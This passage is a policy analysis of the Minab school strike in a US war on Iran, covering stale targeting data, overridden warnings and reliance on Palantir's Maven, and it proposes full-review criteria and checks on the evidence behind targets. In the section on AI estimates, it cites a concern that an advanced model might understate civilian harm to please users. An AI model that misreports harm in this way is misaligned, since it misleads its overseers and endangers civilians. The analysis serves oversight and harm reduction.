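Nearly everything known about the decisions inside the US military comes from anonymous officials, whose accounts reached the public mainly through CNN and Bloomberg News. The Hindustan Times credits Bloomberg with the main findings that the Los Angeles Times reports, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

These officials trace the error to an old entry in data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies much of the military's targeting intelligence. The DIA still classified the building as part of the base, and Central Command used that data to produce its coordinates. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old (cited in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*).

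One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database that informs targeting. This was the essential work of a review, done almost seven years before the strike, but it had no effect on the target list.

It is unclear what happened to the entry after 2019. Specialists designate targets years ahead and may not look at one again until someone considers striking it, according to a former senior defence official in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. But in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complains that the military kept revalidating the school as a target (Kaine, 2026). The letter draws on press reports, so it doesn't settle the matter. If Kaine is right, staff renewed the entry without finding out what had changed, and a rule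 requiring more frequent renewals would not have helped.

In the last days of February the administration ordered an overwhelming opening attack on more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Analysts could not update every record in time, so they began with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites such as the school largely unverified. Starting with mobile targets made sense for finding launchers, which move. However, a fixed site can change its use without moving, and the old coordinates will still direct a missile to it.

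According to CNN's sources, there was another chance to catch the mistake, because the software staff used to develop targets displayed warnings that some records were years old and needed rechecking. LiFO reports that a senior officer had to approve a site before it went on the strike list. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders went ahead despite the warnings, and two of them said the reason was "expediency".

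If this account is accurate, the Minab error was easiest to stop at the approval stage. The warning identified the actual defect, a person with enough authority had to make a decision, and there was time to check because the building would still have been there a week later. This conclusion is tentative because the published accounts don't reproduce the warning on the school's record, and officers can easily come to ignore an alert that appears on many files.

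Central Command's staff then entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists, including checking how each target served the operation's aims, had taken hours in earlier wars, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven. Maven saved time in assembling the list, which is separate from verifying the targets on it. The former official gave distance and the probability of destruction as examples of how planners can rank targets in Maven, and neither reflects the age of the evidence.

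Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and investigators don't know why. This resembles the omission form of automation bias, but that is only an inference, because the officials have not described what any particular person saw or thought.

### The missing civilian-harm team

Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the command later refilled a few posts. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the team out of planning, so restoring the posts alone might not have involved the team in planning.

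A civilian-harm review was not mandatory, but it had become routine. The staff mapped the civilian surroundings, estimated who was present and suggested less dangerous ways to strike. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have exposed the mistake. It seems fairly likely, since someone mapping civilian life around the base would have been looking for places like a school. It's less clear that the team would have reached this site in time. Ten people dividing 1,000 targets among themselves, at an hour per target and ten hours a day, would have needed ten days.

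The same ten people could have done a shallower check, a five-minute internet search for each of the 1,000 sites, in a little over eight hours. Such a search would miss many things, but it could have found this school, which had a website.

### How much AI explains at Minab

In March, former officials told Semafor that people were to blame because analysts had either missed changes in the images and public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) that month also blamed a common human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later agreed that the intelligence was out of date but added that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven.

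A Palantir spokesperson said that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Palantir may be right that Maven did what it was built to do, while the investigators are right that staff relied on it for something else. No published account reports that Maven classified an image of the school as a base. Military Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. That gap matters when software searches images for vehicles, but it has little bearing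 on a building that people had classified years earlier.

Semafor is too generous to AI when it says that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake. A program that compared old and new images might well have detected the fence, and according to Semafor the military already had such technology. But reviewers would normally request the comparison only after noticing an anomaly themselves, and it's unclear whether anyone did. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for facts that would disqualify a target.

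Over-reliance on Maven is harder to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings, because an officer who reads a warning and overrides it is not trusting a machine too much. Both accounts could be true of different people, for instance if the warnings appeared in the target-development software but Maven's users never saw them. Better alerts would help staff who received none, but would do little to stop a commander who had decided that speed came first.

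AI may also have contributed indirectly, by helping staff assemble such a long list so quickly. But the classification had been wrong for most of a decade, including years when staff had far more time. The Revolutionary Guard's naval arm was also high on Central Command's list, so a slower campaign might still have hit the same building on its third day. The best-supported explanation is that people left a false record uncorrected, and that haste and misplaced trust in the software then removed several chances to notice the error.

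The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not met its legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The Hindustan Times quotes the mission's finding of reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike on Lamerd the same day. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the 18-page report is not binding. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

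The mission has a strong case on feasibility. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a delay on the eve of the attack might have lost them the element of surprise. But the United States and Israel launched the first strikes, and the need for surprise did not prevent analysts from correcting the record in 2019 or 2024.

### The unreleased report

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November 2026. The Russian news item *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (72news.ru, 22 November 2026) listed the causes of the strike as still undisclosed.

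The delay occurred even though staff had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. A general from outside Central Command ran a separate investigation and submitted an initial report in April, according to lawmakers. In May the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

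The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources as saying that, by mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, although nobody had made a final decision. Drafts of the annual defence bill in both houses contained language to force the report's release. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send it to the armed services committee, but the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on, so the 30 days would not yet have started.

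Cohen also found that the military had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. His sources called that unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and suspected damage control. Another US official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. Both explanations are possible. While American forces were still striking Iran, Central Command shared what it had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, so other staff had less chance to look for the same fault in their own target lists.

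The public learned about the earlier cases much sooner. Tenet testified 11 weeks after the Belgrade bombing, and Said presented his findings less than 10 weeks after the Kabul strike. According to Common Dreams, Representative Adam Smith complained to Cooper at a hearing in May that the military used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly and then investigate how to prevent them.

### What the three cases share, and where they differ

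These three strikes are known because they went wrong. The public rarely hears about it when a reviewer removes an embassy from a target list, so these cases can show how review fails but not how often it fails.

In all three strikes, reviewers built on an earlier interpretation instead of testing it. In Belgrade it was a set of coordinates, in Kabul the belief that the car belonged to a bomber, and in Minab a label in a database. Legal review gave little protection because a lawyer who receives a file describing a military headquarters will assess the strike as an attack on one.

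In both the Belgrade and Minab strikes, someone in the intelligence services had grounds to question the target, but the concern never reached anyone who would act on it. Said found communication failures in the Kabul strike too, but the main problem there was that the people watching the car agreed with one another.

The cases differ most in how much time there was. The force in Kabul believed it faced an imminent attack. The staff in Belgrade had weeks, and the CIA's proposal got individual attention at several headquarters, but nobody asked where the coordinates came from. At Minab, the US military had years to correct the record but very little time to finalise the list, because its own government had ordered a huge opening attack. More time would probably have helped most at Minab. In Belgrade it would have helped only if somebody had used it to ask about the coordinates.

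The missing facts also differed. A current list of embassies would have prevented the strike on the one in Belgrade, and an up-to-date target database would have prevented the strike on the school. The drone operators could not have learned what Ahmadi was carrying from any database, and they needed a second explanation of what they were watching.

Minab is also the only one of the three strikes in which, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders set aside an explicit warning about the evidence. Reviewers in Belgrade and Kabul failed to see that something was wrong. At Minab, the review process had produced the right warning, but commanders could approve the target without anyone first checking whether the building was still military.

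## Deciding which strikes need full review and who must approve them

The US military already requires more senior approval for some strikes than for others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) bases the level of approval mainly on how many civilians the staff expect a strike to kill or injure, but also on political risk and whether the target is a certain kind of site. Rules for which strikes must get full deliberative review could borrow much of this system, but they would also have to consider how strong the identification of the target is. The staff currently record only whether someone has identified the target, and a weak identification gets no more scrutiny than a strong one.

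### The five levels of collateral damage estimation

Analysts draw a hazard area around the target and look for anything civilian inside it. Its radius is the distance within which a weapon could do more than a set amount of harm. If the area contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can normally stop. Otherwise, they move to the next level and specify the weapon more narrowly, which usually makes the area smaller.

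| Level | What the analyst considers | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity, rules of engagement, civilian uses, toxic or flood hazards, and a radius that covers almost any conventional US weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | A radius for precision-guided weapons | Precision-guided weapons |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | That combination only |
| 4 | How strongly nearby buildings are built, usually with a bomb that bursts underground or inside the target | That combination, sometimes with a recommended direction of attack |
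| 5 | A prediction of civilian casualties | The attack, sometimes only by day or only by night |

A strike with a "low" estimate can still put people in danger. Up to level 3, the limit is a 10 percent chance of seriously wounding an unprotected person standing in the open. At level 4, analysts assume that people are indoors and accept up to 1 percent structural damage to their buildings. The method doesn't account for weapons that malfunction, ammunition that explodes inside the target, or unpredictable passers-by. Each level also restricts the attackers further, which can make the mission more likely to fail or more dangerous for the crew.

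### The casualty cutoff

Only level 5 can end in a final estimate of "high". For each affected building, analysts calculate:

predicted casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Analysts take the number of people from a regional table with separate figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is 1 near the explosion and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half of the radius touches. Targets with both military and civilian uses always get a level 5 analysis, and analysts normally count everyone inside them as a civilian.

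The analysts then compare the total with the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, which Dorsey fears officers come to treat as an allowance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give no number. The president or the Secretary of Defense sets the value for each operation, and if they don't, the regional commander may. If the predicted toll exceeds the cutoff both day and night, the target is "5 High" and goes up the chain of command. If it exceeds the cutoff only by day, the analyst can call the target "low" and restrict the attack to night. The Pentagon has since dropped the value from its doctrine, so commanders may now use a different test.

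### No-strike and restricted lists

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide protected sites into two categories. The more sensitive one includes embassies, hospitals, schools, refugee camps, dams and nuclear power plants. The other covers housing, markets, restaurants, banks, food stores and most of the electricity system. If the enemy has put a listed site to military use, the regional commander or a delegate must remove it from the no-strike list before anyone can approve a strike on it. Forces may skip this step if they are taking fire from the site, or if intelligence confirms the military use and the strike can't wait.

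A school inside a military base should have its own record, and staff must assume it is still a school unless someone confirms otherwise. This rule would have suited the Minab case well, but it works only if someone has entered the school in the database.

A separate *restricted target list* holds lawful targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions, for instance because an attack would pollute a river or destroy a useful source of intelligence. Each entry gives the restriction, the reason for it and the official who must approve an attack. The list is a good model for a full-review tier because staff settle who has approval authority before the pressure of a campaign begins.

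### Sensitive Target Approval and Review

Every "5 High" target is also a "sensitive target" and goes through Sensitive Target Approval and Review. A target also goes through this review if the political consequences or other harmful effects of striking it could exceed limits in the operation's rules of engagement. A target near a border is sensitive if the attackers can't keep the weapon's effects from crossing it. A risk of toxic fumes or serious environmental damage can also send a target to review, even when the casualty estimate is low. The 2009 Joint Staff briefing adds targets that the president or the secretary has designated because attacking them carries too much strategic risk.

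The regional command identifies the target as sensitive and sends the case to the Secretary of Defense or the president for approval, unless orders have delegated that power. Neither document gives the thresholds or describes how the secretary's staff examine a case. If the staff rely on the command's file, an error in it could reach the president unnoticed.

### Criteria for a full-review tier

These rules suggest six criteria for full review. The approval levels in the table are a proposal, and they differ because the criteria call for different kinds of judgement.

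| Criterion | Full review when | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths | The upper end of the casualty estimate exceeds the cutoff | Secretary of Defense |
| Leadership | The target is a head of government or a senior command centre | President or secretary |
| Dams and power systems | The attack could flood homes or cut power to hospitals or water pumps | Regional commander, or the secretary for a long or widespread outage |
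| Nuclear sites | A reactor or nuclear material is the target or lies in the hazard area | President or secretary |
| Third countries | The effects could cross a border or kill another country's officials | Secretary, after consulting diplomats |
| Doubtful identity | The evidence is old, comes from one source, or carries an unresolved warning | Operational commander, once an independent analyst has confirmed the target |

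Casualty estimates alone would miss several of these cases. A strike on a president in a remote villa might have no predicted civilian casualties and still widen the war. The Naval Oceanographic Office can estimate how many people a flood from a breached dam would kill, and analysts add that figure to their total, but the casualty formula has no equivalent term for patients who die when a hospital loses power.

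Doubt about a target's identity is the most important criterion to add. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. But the analyst who estimates the damage only has to confirm that someone else has identified the target. A wrong identification also lowers the estimate. If the file calls a school a barracks, the estimate leaves out the children inside, because the method counts civilians around a military target but not the people assumed to be its garrison. The estimate for the Minab strike probably left out the pupils for this reason.

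The 2009 briefing listed buildings of unknown function among the protected sites, but the 2015 categories don't include them. An age limit on evidence would be another simple safeguard. For damage estimates, commands must already use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days with a waiver, but this limit doesn't apply to the database record of what a building is.

A defence secretary is well placed to judge whether killing a foreign leader is worth the risk of a wider war, but has no special ability to tell a barracks from a school. When it is unclear what a target is, the case should therefore go to someone with better evidence, who need not be more senior.

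The full-review tier also has to stay small. Flats and restaurants are protected sites, so a rule requiring full review for every target near one would cover most of a city. Troops defending themselves need an exemption, as they have under the existing rules.

### Sorting three hypothetical targets

Suppose a staff is considering three fixed targets, and the casualty cutoff is 10.

The first is an air-defence radar on a hill, far from any building. Analysts intercepted its signals yesterday and have a recent image of it. The estimate is low, at level 1, and no criterion applies, so the ordinary process is enough. If the radar stood close to a neutral country's border, the strike might need the secretary's approval.

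An old record describes the next target as a barracks at the edge of a base. The nearest houses are outside the hazard area of a small guided bomb, so the collateral damage estimate is low at level 3, and the existing rules would leave the decision with the command. The strike should still get full review because nobody has recently checked what the building is.

The last target is an electricity control centre in a city, which serves both an air-defence headquarters and a hospital. The weapon would affect 10,000 square feet of the centre, which holds 1.8 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.4 at night, so analysts predict 18 casualties there by day and 4 at night. The outer half of the weapon's radius also covers a fifth of a 30,000-square-foot block of flats, which holds two residents per 1,000 square feet by day and four at night. Analysts apply a casualty factor of 0.25 to the flats,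 which adds 3 casualties by day and 6 at night.

The totals are 21 by day and 10 at night, so the target counts as "low" if the attack is at night. Under the proposed criteria it would still get full review, because cutting the power could kill patients. Reviewers could then ask whether the hospital has generators and whether another weapon could disable the headquarters alone.

### Estimates just under the threshold

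The control centre's night estimate of 10 depends on rough inputs. Analysts round the affected share of a building to the nearest 5 percent. If they put 25 percent of the flats inside the radius instead of 20, the total rounds up to 12 and the strike becomes "5 High". If one corner of the flats falls within the inner half of the radius, the casualty factor for the affected part rises from 0.25 to 1 and the total becomes 28.

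A casualty estimate can fall just below the cutoff without anyone cheating. Moving the aim point away from the flats is a recommended way to protect civilians, and it can make a strike safer. But a shift of a few metres can reduce the predicted toll by far more than it reduces the real danger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting the estimate as a precise casualty count. A better rule would require full review whenever reasonable changes to the inputs push the estimate over the cutoff.

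### Delegation in a large campaign

Brian Hudson, an independent journalist, writes in Foreign Policy In Focus that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. If one in twenty of those strikes had needed the Secretary of Defense's approval, the Secretary would have had to consider 675 cases.

A government can reduce that load by delegating approval, or by raising the cutoff so that fewer strikes exceed it. Either way, some strikes may no longer need the secretary's approval, though the danger to civilians is the same. This can be sensible, since a commander in the region may know more about the target than the secretary does. But the extra scrutiny may disappear along with the secretary's approval, so orders that delegate approval should still require the same review.

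### When the AI's estimate decides whether anyone checks it

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical system that ranks targets and estimates the civilian harm from striking each one. If a headquarters used those estimates to choose strikes for full review, a single fault could both produce a wrong target and keep that strike from getting full review.

A list of 1,000 targets might include 20 isolated civilian buildings mislabelled as military. If the headquarters reviews only the 100 targets with the highest predicted civilian casualties, it could miss all 20, because the people inside are not counted as civilians and each building could have an estimate of zero. A random sample of 100 targets would include two of these buildings on average.

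Rosen and Anderson-Samways also worry that an advanced model might tell its users what they want to hear, for instance by understating civilian harm when an accurate figure would obstruct the mission. They base this concern on experiments with commercial models, which don't show how often a military system would do it. Mislabelling can happen without such behaviour, since ordinary software working correctly from a bad record would have the same effect. Some review criteria should therefore use facts that don't depend on the system's labels, such as the date of the last image or the distance to a border. Reviewing a small random sample of strikes would add protection.

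### Allies with different rules

In Afghanistan, where US forces fought alongside a NATO-led coalition, American rules of engagement covered American aircraft and other rules covered everyone else's, according to the Joint Staff briefing. A strike on the same building could therefore need a different official's approval depending on whose aircraft was available.

Allies can share a method for estimating damage but differ on how much expected harm requires senior approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow commands to give the 2015 instruction to foreign governments for combined operations, but each country may still set its own threshold. A coalition commander could in principle avoid a strict rule by choosing another country's aircraft, although nothing in the briefing suggests that anyone did. A coalition could prevent this by tying the review requirement to the target, so that it applies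 whichever country carries out the strike.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

Their reading is probably right, and members of Congress who want to extend the directive appear to share it. But a strike that Maven proposes must still comply with the law of war and go through the no-strike check and the damage estimate. On this reading, the directive sets no requirements for the software itself, such as how well it must perform in tests and what records it must keep. The boundary is also unclear for a system like Maven, which passes the firing order to the guns as soon as someone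 approves it.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a revised directive to require one named, accountable person for each engagement and careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage of targeting. Naming an accountable person is practical even in a large campaign. But reviewing every target at every stage would spread reviewers very thinly over thousands of strikes, and reserving full review for the gravest strikes would use their time better.

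### The fiscal 2027 defence bills

Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to revise the directive. The new policy would cover systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, and its requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and auditability would vary with risk. The text quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* also names target development and weaponeering, so the policy would cover tools like Maven.

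Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but doubted that officials would loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the tools improved. Hudson thinks the provision is too weak because it wouldn't suspend a system after a strike that caused grave civilian harm. He proposes automatically pausing comparable missions while independent reviewers examine the data and the approval process. The pause could stop a shared fault from causing more deaths, but it could also take away a useful tool during a war even if the software wasn't at fault.

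The committee's bill would also create a department-wide programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents. It would speed up the deployment of new AI models, which could increase the number of systems that need oversight.

The House passed its version of the bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists the incident programme among the bill's contents but doesn't mention section 1513, so it is unclear whether the bill still included that section when it passed.

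MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee had approved its own bill 18 to 9 in June. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the bill would require rules on testing and human oversight before the Pentagon prototypes or fields AI in weapons. If "in weapons" has its usual meaning, the Senate text could leave out decision-support systems, as the directive does. On 14 July senators voted 50 to 46 in favour of moving towards debate on the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, and the Senate had still not taken it up when the House voted.

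Section 1513 can bind the Pentagon only after both chambers agree on a final text and the president signs it. Even then, the Pentagon would write the detailed requirements. The committee's summary calls for rules that reflect risk, but it doesn't specify which strikes are risky enough to need full review or who should approve them.

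## Checking the evidence behind a target

Once a strike qualifies for full review, the reviewers should check the facts in its target package before they look at what the software recommends. A high rank in Maven is not evidence that the target is labeled correctly. Reviewers need to know what the place is now, what evidence supports that, when someone last checked, and whether any other record contradicts it.

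### What the file has to prove

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the US military's detailed standards for this work in *Target Development Standards*, a 230-page instruction issued in 2016. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes the instruction's warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

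One of the instruction's examples is a front company that ships weapons for a terrorist network. The network is the adversary and the company is the target. A file on the company therefore contains three claims: that it occupies this address, ships weapons, and does so for the network. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the reports on the shipments may be excellent while the address information is five years old. In Belgrade, the CIA knew what the arms directorate did but misidentified its building. At Minab, the military had the right coordinates for a building whose function had changed.

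A validation board can do its job properly and still approve either strike, because it asks whether a target that fits the description would be lawful and worth attacking. Vetting checks whether the description is accurate. The 2018 doctrine makes vetting optional, but it should be compulsory for strikes that get full review.

### Dates and origins

Suppose a package describes a building as a brigade's communications workshop. It cites a database entry revised last year, a three-week-old satellite image, an intelligence report from 2023, an allied service's report from 2025 and a summary by the decision-support software. The package looks recent and well supported.

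A reviewer then traces each item back to its source. The database entry was revised last year, but only to correct the spelling of the town, and it relies on an observation from 2014. The 2023 report cites the database, the ally repeats the 2023 report, and the software summarises all of them. The satellite image is new, but it shows only a roof and a car park, which a clinic could also have. The file's only observation of what people do in the building is therefore 12 years old.

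A package should therefore give the date when someone observed each fact, separately from the date of the document that reports it. It should also give each fact's source. Two sources are independent only if a mistake in one would not have produced the same mistake in the other. Last month's intercepted radio traffic and a photograph of army lorries in the yard would probably be independent, but two agencies' reports from the same informant would not.

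The Joint Chiefs of Staff let a commander extend the age limit on images if intelligence shows no sign of change in the civilian objects nearby. But this condition can be met even if nobody has looked for changes. A waiver of the limit would be stronger evidence that nothing had changed if the officer who signed it had to say what the staff examined and when.

Reviewers can also ask what they would expect to see if the file were wrong. If the workshop were really a clinic, there might be ambulances outside or a queue on weekday mornings. Looking for those signs would test the file better than collecting more pictures of the roof.

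### Records that disagree

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators regarded the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures in the Minab case. A full review therefore has to search beyond the database that produced the target. Somebody must know which other systems exist and have permission to read them, which can be difficult when agencies restrict access to their files. A staff could do this more easily for a few dozen grave strikes than for a thousand.

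Online maps, business directories, school websites and social media are easier to search, but they can mislead. A closed clinic may stay on a map for years, and an enemy who knows that reviewers look for school websites could make one for a school that doesn't exist. A public source that contradicts the file doesn't prove the file wrong, but it should delay the strike until someone explains the contradiction, because a fixed target will usually still be there.

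### Keeping the no-strike list current

Each regional commander approves the no-strike list for their region and should appoint one coordinator to manage it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the records of schools, embassies and religious sites, and its medical intelligence centre covers hospitals. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask the State Department and other civilian agencies to report where they operate, but cannot require them to do so. This is a serious gap, and a similar one contributed to the Belgrade strike.

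If a site is at risk, a command may add it to the no-strike list immediately and verify the details afterwards. This is sensible because omitting a site that should be protected may get people killed, which is worse than mistakenly protecting a military building for a few days.

To build the no-strike list, staff can begin by searching the military's central facilities database for category codes, such as 49610 for primary and secondary schools. Whenever the no-strike list or a target list changes, they compare the two to find any building that appears on both. This comparison cannot find a school that the database records only as part of a military base, because the search for schools will not return it and it will be missing from the no-strike list.

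The DIA also checks entries for faults such as duplicate identification numbers, mismatched names and wrong category codes. A program can find duplicates using the database alone, but finding a wrong code usually requires outside evidence.

Routine reviews of the list may cover only additions and deletions, on the grounds that someone has already verified the rest. This is fairly safe for civilians, since an out-of-date entry mostly protects a building that no longer needs it. The greater danger comes from places missing from the list, which staff can find only by examining the ground around each target.

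When a military base contains a protected site such as a school, the base belongs on the target list and the school on the no-strike list. Both may have the same identification number, with only a code, a suffix or a name to tell them apart, so reviewers should compare outlines on a map as well as numbers. They should also check the date of their copy of the no-strike list, because units without access to the central database may receive it by email.

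### Civilian life around the target

Analysts use *pattern of life* to mean who comes to a place, when, and what they do there. A school looks deserted at night and during holidays, and a market may fill up only one morning a week. A satellite that passes at the same hour each day could miss both the pupils and the shoppers. An empty street is evidence of safety only if somebody watched it when people would normally be there.

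Poor images make the evidence harder to check. Margulies notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that Said, the inspector general who reviewed the Kabul strike, found that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake. Continuous surveillance also requires drones and analysts, and enemy air defences may keep the drones away early in a war. Reviewers would then have to rely on public sources and older images from different hours and seasons. Margulies cites work by the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, that suggests AI could supply more information about civilian routines.

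Margulies reports that in 2022 the research organisation RAND found that training in avoiding civilian harm was "negligible" in many US commands. RAND also found that the military had no adequate structure for tracking trends in civilian harm. The Pentagon responded to such criticism in August 2022 with its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan.

### Which standards still apply

The legal duty to verify targets remains in force, and the 2018 targeting doctrine was still on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's chart in 2025. The detailed rules in the 2015 no-strike instruction and the 2016 target development instruction are less certain to be current. The Pentagon did not write either document for public release, so it could have replaced both without outsiders knowing.

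It is also unclear whether the 2022 action plan is still policy. Its formal status may matter less than Hegseth's cuts to the staff who carried it out. Central Command has since strengthened its procedures for rechecking planned targets before anyone authorises a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. That account does not give the new rules, such as how old a record may be or who must recheck it.

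### Why several signatures may amount to one check

An analyst, a targeting specialist, a lawyer and a commander may all sign a target package, but the extra signatures add little if everyone relied on the same record. Military experts told Semafor that the military would have taken the Minab site off the target list if it had identified the site as a school. That is probably true, but it means the later reviewers depended on one identification.

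According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that US intelligence maps, like the database, did not show the building's conversion to a school. Comparing the two might therefore not have alerted an officer to the change.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose three reviewers examine each target, and each of them misses 30 percent of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same wrong target is

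0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from faults in a database that all three use. In 15 percent of cases the database misleads everyone at once. Each reviewer also misses another 15 percent independently, so the chance that all three miss is about

0.15 + 0.15³ = 0.153, or 15 percent.

This formula is slightly simplified because it doesn't adjust the independent misses for cases already missed because of the shared fault. The exact figure is 15.5 percent. Out of 100 wrong targets, about 15 would get past all three reviewers, compared with about three if they were independent.

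| Who checks the target | Wrong targets that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers | 2.7% |
| Three reviewers who share a database | about 15% |
| Ten reviewers who share a database | about 15% |
| Two who share a database, and one with separate evidence | about 5% |
| The same, but the third reviewer misses half of all errors | about 9% |

Adding reviewers barely helps when they all depend on the same data. Replacing one of the three reviewers with one who uses separate evidence cuts missed errors by about two thirds. A mediocre reviewer with separate evidence is more useful than a better one who consults the same database as the others. Nobody has published the real proportion of shared errors, so the table is useful for designing a review but not for predicting how many errors the review will miss.

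The law alone does not close this gap, because it judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them. As Margulies points out, a commander in the field can't start a new research project on everyone an intelligence service lists as a terrorist leader.

Margulies concludes that the state itself must deal with avoidable errors in its intelligence. He bases this on the duty of "constant care" for civilians in Article 57, which he applies to institutions as well as to the people planning an attack. Most analysts discuss the duty only in relation to individual planners. Margulies accepts that his version demands only good faith, so governments would keep a lot of freedom.

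His proposed remedies, drawn from administrative law, would have a government assess how a policy is likely to affect civilians, give reasons for adopting it, and consult other agencies and outside groups. This process would be far too slow for a single target, and no military would invite outside comments on a secret war plan. But an internal version could have suited the decision before the Iran war to leave fixed sites largely unverified. That decision put civilians at many sites at risk, and one written objection might have changed it.

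### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

AI could also check targets by searching for facts that would disqualify them, such as a report that contradicts the database. A program could recheck thousands of records every night, which no human staff could do. Analysts would spend some time on its false alarms. When it misses a problem, the review is no weaker than it would have been without the program, provided that people have not relaxed their own checks because they rely on it.

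Maven reportedly gained functions of this kind after the Minab strike. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. It can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag anomalies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information to its targeting process. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* describes tools that look for inconsistencies and gaps human reviewers missed. Both accounts rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so they don't confirm each other.

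Neither gives any test results. To judge the checker, outsiders would need to know how many planted or known errors it finds, how often it raises false alarms, which databases it can search, and whether staff must resolve a warning before the strike goes ahead. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in an interview published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that the burden is on the technology industry to show that AI has real benefits. He was talking about AI in general, but the standard is fair for his company's product.

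Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that introducing Maven, the wider system, reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in civilian deaths after the military adopted AI doesn't prove that AI caused it, since more strikes could also have raised the number. The criticism also concerns Maven's introduction, so it doesn't show whether a checking function added years later works. It still puts the burden of proof on those who say the software protects civilians.

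A checker can share the faults of the system it checks. If it reads only the data already in Maven, it may miss a note in an unconnected system. If it uses the same image-recognition model that labelled the target, it may misread the picture in the same way. If its instructions describe the building as a barracks, it may discount signs that it isn't. A more independent checker would use another model and fresh images, and would identify the building without seeing the existing label.

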